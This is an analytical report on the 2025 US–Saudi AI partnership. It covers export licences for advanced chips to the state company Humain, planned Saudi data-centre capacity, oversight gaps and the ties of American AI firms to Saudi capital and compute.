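# Frontier AI computing in Saudi Arabia: the dispute over the US–Saudi AI partnership

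## What the two governments agreed and what has been built

In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, and Washington approved the sale of advanced AI chips to Humain, a Saudi state company. Critics object to placing the computing power for the most capable AI systems under an absolute monarchy. Defenders answer that the deal ties a wavering partner to American technology and keeps China out. Both positions depend partly on how much computing power Saudi Arabia will have, and as of December 2026 most of it is planned but not yet built.

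### Compute, and why its location matters

"Compute" means the chips, power and buildings used to train and run AI models. In training, many chips work together, often for months, to set the numbers (the model weights) that determine how a model behaves. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests or do work. "Frontier AI" means the most capable models at a given time, and training them takes the largest sites. Companies usually describe a data centre by its power capacity, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Researchers compare different chips by converting their computing power into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

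American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the US government controls where they go under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers "dual-use" items, which have both commercial and possible military applications, according to a House Republican Policy Committee briefing on the Saudi agreements. A company that wants to ship advanced chips to a Saudi buyer needs an export licence from the Commerce Department, which can attach conditions.

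A data centre is also subject to the laws of the country it stands in. Local police can enter the building, and local courts can give orders to the people who run it. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that a host government can tax the operators, make cloud providers work with local partners and enforce rules on where data stays. It can also inspect a site on its own soil more easily than a service that reaches its citizens from another continent. But they add that a data centre Microsoft builds in Kenya is still largely foreign-operated, and that Kenya does not automatically control the models on it. Location also does not determine who uses the machines, since customers can rent many of them remotely, a point also made in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of where the largest AI systems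 are located. In Humain's case, however, the Saudi state is both the host and the owner of the operating company.

### Who controls Humain

Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy. The king appoints the ministers and the members of the Consultative Council, which reviews and proposes laws but cannot enact them. The country has no elected national legislature and bans political parties. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is also prime minister. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia and US seal major AI and civil nuclear agreements* (2025) reports that he co-chaired the November 2025 summit at the White House in that role.

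The crown prince chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which launched Humain in May 2025. The company builds data centres, sells cloud services and develops an Arabic language model called ALLaM. On 1 November 2026 the oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, leaving the PIF with 51% (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). Aramco has private shareholders, but the Saudi state holds the great majority of its shares, so the purchase brought Humain new money without adding an owner independent of the state. The crown prince can direct Humain through the PIF, but the ownership figures don't show whether he intervenes in particular contracts.

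### From Riyadh to Washington

The first round of deals came with President Trump's visit to Riyadh in May 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the visit announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States. This included $20 billion from the Saudi developer DataVolt for American data centres and energy infrastructure, and another $80 billion of technology investment in both countries by DataVolt and five American companies, among them Google, Oracle and the chip designer AMD. The fact sheet gave no chip numbers, but Nvidia said at the time that Humain planned up to 500 MW of AI data centres over five years, beginning with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

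Progress was slower than the Gulf governments had hoped. In AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*, Robert Mogielnicki mentions two of the usual explanations, China's role in the region and resistance inside the US bureaucracy. The crown prince's trip to Washington in November restarted the process. On 18 November the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI. The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed the Strategic AI Partnership. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) places the signing on the sidelines of the state visit.

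The Commerce Department announced its chip approvals the same day. Humain and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions that the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not specify. Reuters, in a report carried by the radio station KFGO, valued 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion and noted that a few hours earlier Humain had announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The licence would cover about 6% of that number, but this somewhat overstates the shortfall, because Humain's plan ran over three years and included sites in the United States, where chips need no export licence.

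### What the published texts contain

The State Department's four-paragraph *Joint Statement* (2025) lists what the two governments will work on together, namely the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications, infrastructure, "national capabilities" and investment. The governments cite Saudi Arabia's land, energy and location as reasons to build there, and they intend the sites to serve "local, regional, and global demand". This matters to the dispute because it means both governments expect foreigners to use computing power on Saudi soil. *Saudi Arabia, US forge AI strategic partnership* (Gad, 2025) reports that the Saudi communications ministry described the agreement slightly more broadly, adding joint research and the transfer of knowledge.

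The White House's *Fact Sheet* of 18 November covers the memorandum in one sentence, stating that the agreement gives Saudi Arabia access to leading American AI systems and protects American technology from "foreign influence".

Neither text mentions safety tests for AI models, the reporting of AI incidents or human rights. Neither gives quantities, dates or consequences for breaching the agreement. In the same fact sheet, the White House promised that cooperation under a separate civil nuclear agreement would meet "strong nonproliferation standards". The only comparable standard it named for AI was keeping foreign influence away from the technology.

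These omissions are suggestive but not conclusive, because the joint statement is a press document about the agreement, not the agreement itself, and fuller terms may exist. Mogielnicki raised the possibility that the governments had privately settled a longer schedule of chip exports. He also considered the opposite reading, that Washington kept the first allotment small to preserve its leverage. Opponents are not the only ones who object to the secrecy. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that favours expanding American compute in the Gulf, has asked the Commerce Department to publish its conditions for the chips.

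The general language the governments agreed also leaves much to individual contracts. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that four Gulf projects differ considerably in how much operational control American companies keep and how clear the rules are. No multilateral agreement settles these terms either. As of January 2026, Saudi Arabia had not joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries concerned with AI and chip supply chains, although Qatar and the UAE had. Asked about this, the US official Jacob Helberg pointed to the bilateral AI deal, according to Gulf News' *Major move*.

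### What is running, what has a licence and what is a plan

Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data-centre capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official data reported in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock 2026, Fortune). The figure covers data centres for all uses, including ordinary storage and business software, so the capacity for AI must be smaller, though it is unclear by how much.

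The licensed chips would add a modest amount of capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ran about 100,000 chips of the same generation on a little over 200 MW in December 2025. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would need roughly 70 MW. The approval also only limits how many chips Humain may buy, and does not mean that they are in use.

Humain's largest recent step with Nvidia is of similar size. In October 2026, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported an 84 MW expansion, which EconoTimes puts at about 27,000 chips. Only 14 MW (about 6,000 chips) was due to start arriving in the last quarter of 2026. The other 70 MW would use Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, from mid-2027, and still depended on final agreements. An unnamed American customer would take 50 of the 84 MW. Humain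 did not make clear whether the expansion counts towards its earlier targets or is additional.

A second line of hardware comes from AMD and the networking company Cisco. Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, described that partnership as expanding at the end of August and expected Amazon's Saudi cloud project to launch in 2026. The joint venture with AMD and Cisco aims for up to 1 GW by 2030, but it would be a mistake to count this as existing capacity. It is uncertain how many AMD systems are already in use by customers.

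Construction is at an early stage:

- At Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea coast, Humain and DataVolt have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The companies expect it to enter service in 2028, as Sina's *HUMAIN与DataVolt扩大合作，启动沙特AI数据中心建设* (2026) reported. An earlier version of the plan had 300 MW running by that year.
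- In Riyadh, a 100 MW centre worth about $1 billion was still out to tender in mid-October, in the account of MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).
- For a much larger campus of 6 GW, Humain had got as far as bringing in a contractor for early work on the infrastructure, as MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported in September.

The American AI companies' plans include a 500 MW project with Elon Musk's company xAI, which would be larger than anything now under construction.

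The targets have meanwhile grown. In September 2026, Hancock reported that Humain aimed to have 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. By November, the 2030 target was 3 GW of "AI data centre capacity", according to the press release reproduced in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026), though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. To reach 3 GW, Humain would have to build, in about four years, roughly seven times what the entire country added between 2021 and early 2026.

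### The search for money

Aramco is to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and other digital assets. A week after that deal closed, Humain signed two loan agreements worth up to $667 million with the state's National Infrastructure Fund. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) described them as the first under a new lending programme for AI data centres. According to Nexithon Technologies' trade newsletter *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million pays for chips drawing about 25 MW, while up to $373 million pays for substations and power lines that could one day serve 1 GW. The state is paying for grid connections well before it has the chips or customers to use them.

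So far most of this money comes from the Saudi state, through different accounts. Humain also wants private investors, partly because the PIF has told its companies to draw less on the fund. Hancock reports a planned $2.5 billion fund for data centres and preparations for a stock-market listing, which the chief executive, Tareq Amin, hopes to complete in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) noted in September that Humain had not set a size or a firm timetable for the offering. One adviser told Hancock that a 2029 listing would come in the middle of construction, with most of the spending still ahead.

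Outside investors might also help Humain get chips. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain was preparing for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. The UAE has an export-control status, A:5, under which G42 can buy advanced chips without individual licences until 2027. Saudi Arabia did not have that status as of September 2026.

### How large is the Saudi share?

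*Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that in 2025 the United States held about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries, including Saudi Arabia. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based partly on customs records, is that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Because the methods differ, the gap between the two estimates is not evidence that other countries' share has grown.

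According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, xAI's Colossus centre in Tennessee runs on gas turbines with a capacity of roughly 460 MW, about the capacity of all Saudi data centres in early 2026. They consider a 100 MW centre large but no longer big enough to train frontier models. The first stages at Oxagon and Riyadh are each that size, which suggests they will be more useful for inference or for smaller models. American sites are also growing, and Epoch AI lists a planned 2.2 GW for Abilene by 2027. If Humain reaches 3 GW in 2030, Saudi Arabia will be a significant host of AI computing, but with a capacity comparable to one or two American campuses.

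A chart on the data site Voronoi (2025) ranked Saudi Arabia third in the world, with over 7 million H100-equivalents, and reduced the American share to just under half, but it appears to have counted planned projects as if they already existed. Epoch AI's database lists three large Saudi projects that add up to about 7.1 million H100-equivalents. All three are marked "planned", with start dates between 2028 and 2031, and Epoch AI estimated their computing power very roughly from the megawatts the developers had announced. All the chips Washington licensed for Humain in November 2025 come to about 90,000 H100-equivalents, using the database's conversion of about 2.5 H100s per Blackwell chip.

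## Export licences and who controls the computing

The Humain licence gives Washington its clearest leverage over Saudi AI because it names a buyer, sets a quantity and carries conditions. But it covers only 35,000 chips, and Humain wants hundreds of thousands more. The dispute is partly about the first 35,000 and partly about what the United States should demand before it approves the rest.

### What Washington approved

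The Commerce Department's wording leaves some doubt about whether the limit of 35,000 applies to each company. The department wrote that "both companies" were receiving approvals to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, without the word "each". Pietsch (2025) reported 35,000 each in the Bloomberg article *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, citing an emailed department statement. That is probably the right reading. If Humain and G42 had to split the allowance equally, Humain could buy only 17,500.

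The department did not publish its security and reporting conditions. It said its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, was "engaging" with the companies about them and would monitor compliance. This suggests that Washington announced the approval before settling all the terms.

Mohammed Soliman, who supports the sale, calls its conditions a "vague mandate" in the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) and asks for them to be published. His reasons are mainly commercial, because investors want to know the rules on site security, cybersecurity and leakage to restricted countries. Washington has published such terms elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, sets out requirements including customer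 checks, laboratory testing and lists of remote users.

### Carnegie's tests and the arithmetic

Six months before the licence was issued, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) set out the most usable standard for judging it. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, they proposed looking at the number of chips, who owns them, the security measures, and what the other side concedes. They wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in May 2025, during President Trump's Gulf tour, with both the Saudi and the Emirati deals in mind.

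They thought that exporting tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would be a manageable risk if the main aim is to keep frontier AI development in the United States. In their view, more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres. They also compared the deals with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's January 2025 plan to cap AI chip exports by country. The rule would have let a foreign company with stringent security buy 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect.

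The table converts the Saudi quantities at 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. This is Carnegie's figure for the GB200, the chip before the GB300, so it may be slightly low.

| Quantity | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's licence | 35,000 | 87,500 |
| Company cap under the AI Diffusion Rule | | 320,000 |
| Carnegie's warning level | | about 400,000 |
| A full 500 MW site | about 250,000 | about 625,000 |
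| Humain's purchase plan, including US sites | 600,000 | 1,500,000 |

The licence allows about a fifth of the warning level. The 500 MW site that Humain has announced with xAI would exceed that level if 100,000 chips need about 200 MW, as Carnegie researchers later estimated for Abilene. Soliman's figure of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt gives the same result.

Humain's 84 MW expansion with Nvidia would hold roughly 27,000 chips, each drawing about 3.1 kilowatts instead of 2. At that rate, the 500 MW site would hold some 160,000 chips, or 400,000 H100-equivalents at 2.5 H100s per chip. That ratio is too low for the expansion, because most of its 84 MW is for Nvidia's faster Vera Rubin generation. On any of these assumptions, a full site would at least reach the warning level.

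However, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy set Carnegie's warning level for the two years to mid-2027, and the frontier has advanced since. If Abilene reaches its planned 2.2 GW, it will have about 2.75 million H100-equivalents by the same conversion, more than four times as many as the Saudi site. Crossing the warning level in 2028 or later would therefore not put Humain at the frontier.

Other dangers don't shrink as the frontier advances. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that tens of thousands of chips are already enough for nuclear weapons modelling and sophisticated intelligence analysis. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that runs nuclear simulations, has 44,000 AMD chips. The pair nevertheless considered limits at this level impractical, because so many buyers can rent clusters of that size remotely.

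Who owns the chips matters as much as how many there are. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy preferred several competing owners to a single state-backed company. Where one buyer gets a large share, they suggested joint ventures with American firms or their subsidiaries. US officials can hold an American owner responsible under US law. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly would have let each trusted American company place up to 7% of its computing power in a single country such as Saudi Arabia, separately from the cap on foreign firms. US officials would therefore have more legal control over 625,000 H100-equivalents if several American companies owned them than if Humain did.

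The licence is acceptable on quantity but poor on ownership, because its only Saudi buyer is a state company. The UAE's preliminary deal at least divided the chips, with 20% for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. The published Saudi texts contain no such division.

The licence is harder to judge on security. Carnegie's list included regular reports on where the chips are, US permission before any transfer, and an end to the recipients' financial and ownership ties with China. Humain may have accepted all of this in private. But Aramco, which now owns 49% of Humain, has a tie that would need explaining, because its venture capital arm joined a $400 million investment round in the Chinese AI company Zhipu in 2024. The investment is not evidence that technology has leaked, and Aramco may since have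 sold its stake.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors first among concessions. The public Saudi commitments, however, are mostly promises to invest in the United States, and the two writers had warned that the headline sums for such promises often include projects already under way.

### Who supervises what is trained there

A further criticism, which would hold even if no chip ever reached China, is that it is unclear who would decide which models Humain may train, inspect the site and learn of accidents. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy listed which country has ultimate authority over AI development as a major issue that even American ownership would leave open. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, also about the May 2025 deals, raised the practical questions of what rights Washington would keep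 over the use of the chips, who could access the data centres remotely, and what penalties would follow a violation. The public documents on Humain still don't settle any of these questions.

Without an agreement to the contrary, the Saudi state has authority over the building. Humain might train a model that turns out to be useful for designing a biological weapon, or lose control of an AI agent during a test. It would have to tell Washington only if its confidential reporting conditions cover such events. They may well not, because export controls mainly concern where a product goes and who uses it. Carnegie's list of safeguards covers chip locations, cybersecurity and customers but does not require model testing or accident reports, so a licence could satisfy the whole list and still leave the safety of the models to Humain.

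American rules on dangerous models would apply only partly to a Saudi site. The closest to such a rule was a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS never enforced that rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the weights control and most of the rest of the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Older restrictions on weapons-related uses and blacklisted users remain. They prohibit certain uses of American technology but don't require anyone to check a model before its release.

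The gap is widest for models that Humain trains itself, because American developers who rent space in Saudi Arabia still have headquarters and staff under US jurisdiction. The problem is mostly a future one, since 87,500 H100-equivalents are too few to compete at the frontier. But requirements for inspection and accident reporting would be easier to write into the next licence than to add once a large site is running.

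### Refusing the next chips

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy see the threat of refusing future licences as Washington's strongest tool. AI chips last three to five years, so an operator needs licences for replacements to keep a data centre running. Humain would face this pressure sooner, because it needs new licences to reach its capacity targets.

The threat of refusing future shipments works better against a government that wants a long-lived computing business than against one that wants a single result quickly. Just Security considered it possible that the Saudi state would take over a data centre if AI became important enough. With spare parts and skilled staff, the machines could then run for years without new shipments from the US, and training a model takes months.

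Washington must also find out that something is wrong. It has no public plan for how many inspectors it would send to Saudi Arabia, and recent experience elsewhere is discouraging:

- Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, even outside China. BIS was still clarifying this two and a half years later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The guidance also allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using their chips until further notice, without defining the term, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).
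- The Singapore-based company Megaspeed made deals for about $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China, according to press reports cited by Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Only in late November 2026 was Washington preparing to put the company on its trade blacklist, according to Reuters' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026).

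Humain should be easier to watch than Megaspeed because it is a single prominent buyer and an inspector can count its chips at a few known sites. Misuse of chips that stay in place is harder to detect, because an inspector would find none missing.

Political will may be the weakest point. The executive branch controls export licences, so Congress has limited direct power over them, as Hancock reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026). Some lawmakers want to change this by adding chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. The Trump administration has promised to keep supporting AI exports to Saudi Arabia.

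Washington has also linked chips to military cooperation. When the United States loosened its export controls on the UAE in July 2026, Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, noted the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. If Saudi Arabia's chips become part of a similar bargain, refusing a licence would make Washington's dealings with Iran harder. Washington might accept that if Humain sent chips to China, but it seems much less likely to do so over an unreported accident or an unsafe model.

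### The case for selling

Defenders of the sales assume that Saudi Arabia will build AI data centres in any case. The Trump administration, including David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in May 2025 that if America did not sell chips to the Gulf, China would. American chips bring American software, cloud companies and engineers, and customers who have built on all of these find it expensive to switch. Soliman, at the Middle East Institute, adds that the small first licence creates a legal route for much larger projects and a model that other countries can copy. He thinks the United States needs this foreign capacity to stay ahead of China in total computing power.

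A Lawfare article suggests that the United States should also seek concessions in return for access, including limits on Saudi and Emirati investment in Chinese AI and the replacement of Chinese cloud providers in government work. Gulf money could then help American cloud companies expand in poorer countries, where Beijing currently spends more on AI infrastructure than Washington.

The UAE offers some evidence that this can work. G42 sold its investments in Chinese firms such as ByteDance, which helped it secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. But the assets went to a new investment vehicle under the UAE's national security adviser, who also controls G42, so the sale changed G42's holdings more than it changed Emirati investment in China.

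Elizabeth Dent, a former Pentagon director for the Gulf, argued in a September 2026 analysis for the Washington Institute that the United States should offer Saudi Arabia more advanced technology in phases. Each phase would be conditional on monitoring of how the chips are used, cybersecurity and enforceable limits on Chinese access. She would also tie AI to the wider relationship, including arms sales and nuclear cooperation.

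On paper, Dent's plan addresses several of the criticisms. But it depends on an administration willing to withhold the next phase, so the doubts about political will still apply. Her conditions focus more on security and China than on testing models, although she calls for shared Gulf standards on responsible AI.

### Could China have supplied the chips?

The claim that China would have filled the order looks weak for 2025. According to estimates in Just Security, SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 and was on course to make 300,000 more in 2025, plus 100,000 of the newer 910C. Chinese companies alone wanted more than that. Huawei's first announced deployment of AI chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips.

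To match the computing power licensed to Humain, China would have had to send Saudi Arabia nearly all the Huawei 910C chips it was expected to make that year, even on the generous assumption that a 910C is as powerful as an Nvidia H100. China could not have come close to supplying enough chips for Humain's full plan.

These 2025 estimates can't show what Huawei will be able to export in 2027 or 2028. More recent production figures could strengthen the administration's argument for later licences. For the first licence, the United States had little competition at this scale and could probably have asked for more. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought at the time that American leverage was likely the greatest it would be for years.

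The defenders have a better case on cloud services and AI models, where China can already compete. Dent reports that in the same week in September that Humain announced projects with Microsoft, Amazon and other American companies, the Saudi telecoms company Mobily agreed to build cloud infrastructure with BytePlus, part of ByteDance. Other Saudi firms announced a finance contract with Tencent Cloud, an Arabic model based on a Chinese platform and a plan to make Lenovo laptops. Lawfare had earlier described Huawei Cloud's work on a big data platform for the Saudi government. So American chips have drawn Humain towards American partners without pushing Chinese companies out of the rest of the Saudi market.

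### Chinese customers in foreign data centres

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting one in another country. On 19 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security brought in a rule against this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a US licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Operators who already serve them have 90 days to get a licence.

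"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip power in US export rules, at one site or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is around 750 H100s, less than 1% of the computing power in Humain's licence. Humain would need further US approval to rent even that share to Chinese companies, unless the work was for commercial recommender systems of the kind that online shops and social media use.

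This rule substantially addresses the fear that China would train its models on Saudi soil, and it has legal force whatever Humain's private conditions contain. BIS also threatened to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. However, enforcement still depends on operators investigating who their customers are and who owns them. Because the rule is aimed at foreign customers, it does not restrict what the Saudi government or Humain does with the same machines.

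### The status that Saudi Arabia lacks

The UAE has already gone further down the path that Dent recommends for Saudi Arabia. But the A:5 status that it gained in July 2026 does not by itself free a country's companies from chip licences. Under the terms in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS kept the general requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved buyers:

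- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned corporations.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and the related company Core42, until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again.

BIS justified the upgrade partly by the UAE's own export controls and by the presence of a US export control officer in the country. Saudi Arabia also appears to remain outside Pax Silica, since Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) names only Israel, the UAE and Qatar as Middle Eastern signatories of the group's November declaration.

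If Saudi Arabia got the UAE's terms, American companies building there would benefit immediately. Humain, as a state-owned corporation, would need its own place on the list. The Emirati list sets no maximum number of chips for any buyer, so once listed, Humain would no longer face a public cap like the one in its current licence. Washington could still remove Humain from the list or let its approval expire.

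## American AI companies that depend on Saudi data centres and money

Humain intends much of its planned computing power for American customers. These customers bring Humain revenue and strengthen its case for more chip licences, but the arrangement means the Saudi state could influence part of their business. How much influence it gains over a company depends on whether it owns shares in the company, provides money the company can't get elsewhere, or controls the machines the company uses.

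### The xAI data centre

The largest of these projects is still mostly a plan. On 19 November 2025, HUMAIN (2025) announced a framework agreement with Elon Musk's xAI for a network of Saudi data centres around a flagship site of more than 500 MW, which would be xAI's first large computing site outside the United States. HUMAIN gave no price or opening date and did not say who would own the chips. xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025) adds only that the two companies will "design, build, and operate" the data centres together.

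Humain will probably own the chips. In a second release that day, HUMAIN (2025) said that it would deploy its planned Nvidia chips itself, with xAI as its partner for the first cluster of about 18,000 GB300s. But in a separate zone in Riyadh, it said, Amazon would deploy and manage the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described Humain as "hosting" xAI, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* (Kahn, 2025). The American export licence also names Humain as the buyer.

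If xAI is a tenant, it can leave more cheaply than an owner could. But the Saudi state would own the machines through Humain, so it could use them for something else by breaking a contract, without having to confiscate anything.

Humain said the first cluster would support both inference and the training of future versions of Grok, xAI's main product. Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that Musk put the first phase at 50 MW. That is about enough power for 18,000 GB300 chips, which would use up half of Humain's licence.

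In spring 2026 the energy news site Latitude Media listed the project as still under construction, and there has been no public sign since that any of it has opened. The unnamed American customer due to take 50 MW of Humain's October expansion could be xAI, since the size matches Musk's first phase, but it could equally be one of Humain's other American partners.

xAI's own position has changed more than the site has. Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, and it now operates as SpaceXAI. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, count 3.6 GW of SpaceX data centres under construction and report that the company plans about 13 GW in 2027. The Saudi site would add about 4% to that. SpaceX also plans to spend more than $74 billion on two data centres in Texas and Arizona, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX To Invest $74 Billion Into Data Center Construction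 Projects* (2026). A company building on this scale could lose its Saudi site without much damage.

### Why American companies look abroad

Smaller companies have fewer choices. In August 2026 Together AI, a San Francisco startup that rents out computing power and runs openly available models for other businesses, agreed to take 250 MW of capacity from Humain's data centres in Saudi Arabia. Its chief executive, Vipul Prakash, blamed cancelled projects and local moratoriums for tightening supply in the United States, according to Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop*.

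American opposition to new data centres is growing. In a Gallup poll in March, 48% of Americans strongly opposed a new data centre in their area and 7% strongly favoured one. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* puts total opposition in the poll at 70%. Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found less opposition, but it rose from 49% to 61% in the four months to the summer of 2026. Opponents included 54% of Republicans and nearly 70% of Democrats, so developers can't avoid opposition simply by moving to states that one party controls.

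Electricity is the other constraint. Getting a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, which imported 71% of the large power transformers it needed in 2023. AGSI warns that new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could lengthen the wait. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* concludes that cheap energy is making the Gulf states "increasingly indispensable" to the expansion of AI.

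That seems too strong. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the same delays but adds that the United States still connects new sites to power faster than almost any other country. Developers with enough money can also rent computing power in the United States. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years for capacity in Tennessee, according to Semafor.

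Saudi Arabia also competes on price. Kahn reports that the kingdom expects to run AI software for 30% less than in the United States, thanks to cheap energy and easy permits. LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), which opposes the Gulf deals in general, argues that companies could find abundant energy in Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway instead. It also warns that once one developer uses cheap Gulf power and capital, its competitors will feel pressure to follow. Together AI's deal fits that warning, although Prakash gave local opposition as his reason.

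### Shares without votes

Humain also owns part of its largest prospective tenant. Zawya reports that Humain invested $3 billion in xAI's last funding round before the merger with SpaceX, and that its stake then became SpaceX shares. A large shareholder can usually vote on directors, press for a board seat, or threaten to sell.

These powers are worth very little at SpaceX. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) states that Musk would keep about 83.6% of the votes after the June listing and control the choice of directors. Humain's holding is also small. EnterpriseAM's *What we know so far about the SpaceX IPO* mentions a possible value of $1.75 trillion for the whole company, and Humain's shares would be about 0.3% of that even if they had doubled in value to $6 billion. Kingdom Holding, the investment company of the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, has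 another 0.34%.

Musk's control of SpaceX prevents other shareholders from outvoting him on behalf of a foreign government, but it also means they can't stop him from doing that government a favour. To influence the company, Saudi Arabia would need good relations only with Musk. There is no public evidence that Humain has used its stake to influence SpaceX's decisions.

### Money that a company can't replace

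An investor without votes can still refuse to take part in the next funding round. That threat works only if the company can't raise the money elsewhere, and SpaceX has many other sources. It aimed to raise $75 billion from its listing. Its prospectus shows net spending of $16.7 billion on investments in the first three months of 2026, so Humain's $3 billion would cover a little over two weeks of that spending.

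The American video startup Luma AI is in a weaker position. Humain led a $900 million funding round that valued Luma at $4 billion, and Luma is to be the anchor customer of Project Halo, a Saudi cluster planned to reach 2 GW, according to EnterpriseAM. Humain's joint venture with AMD and Cisco is to begin with a 100 MW data centre for Luma. If Luma and Humain fell out, Luma might have to replace its main investor and its supplier of computing power at the same time. The other investors in the round, including AMD and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, give it some protection.

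Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said that the company's planned global fund, worth $10 billion or more, will invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to basing staff in the kingdom. Hancock quotes him as saying, "We don't do passive investments." Amin expected the fund to launch by the end of 2026.

Saudi Arabia isn't the only investor to tie investment to purchases. AMD, for example, invested in Luma and also makes the chips that Luma will use. But AMD has no legal authority over Luma, while a company that accepts Humain's terms will have either machines or employees under Saudi law. That makes the relationship harder to leave than a purely financial one, which a company can end by finding other investors.

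### Anthropic's distinction between money and machines

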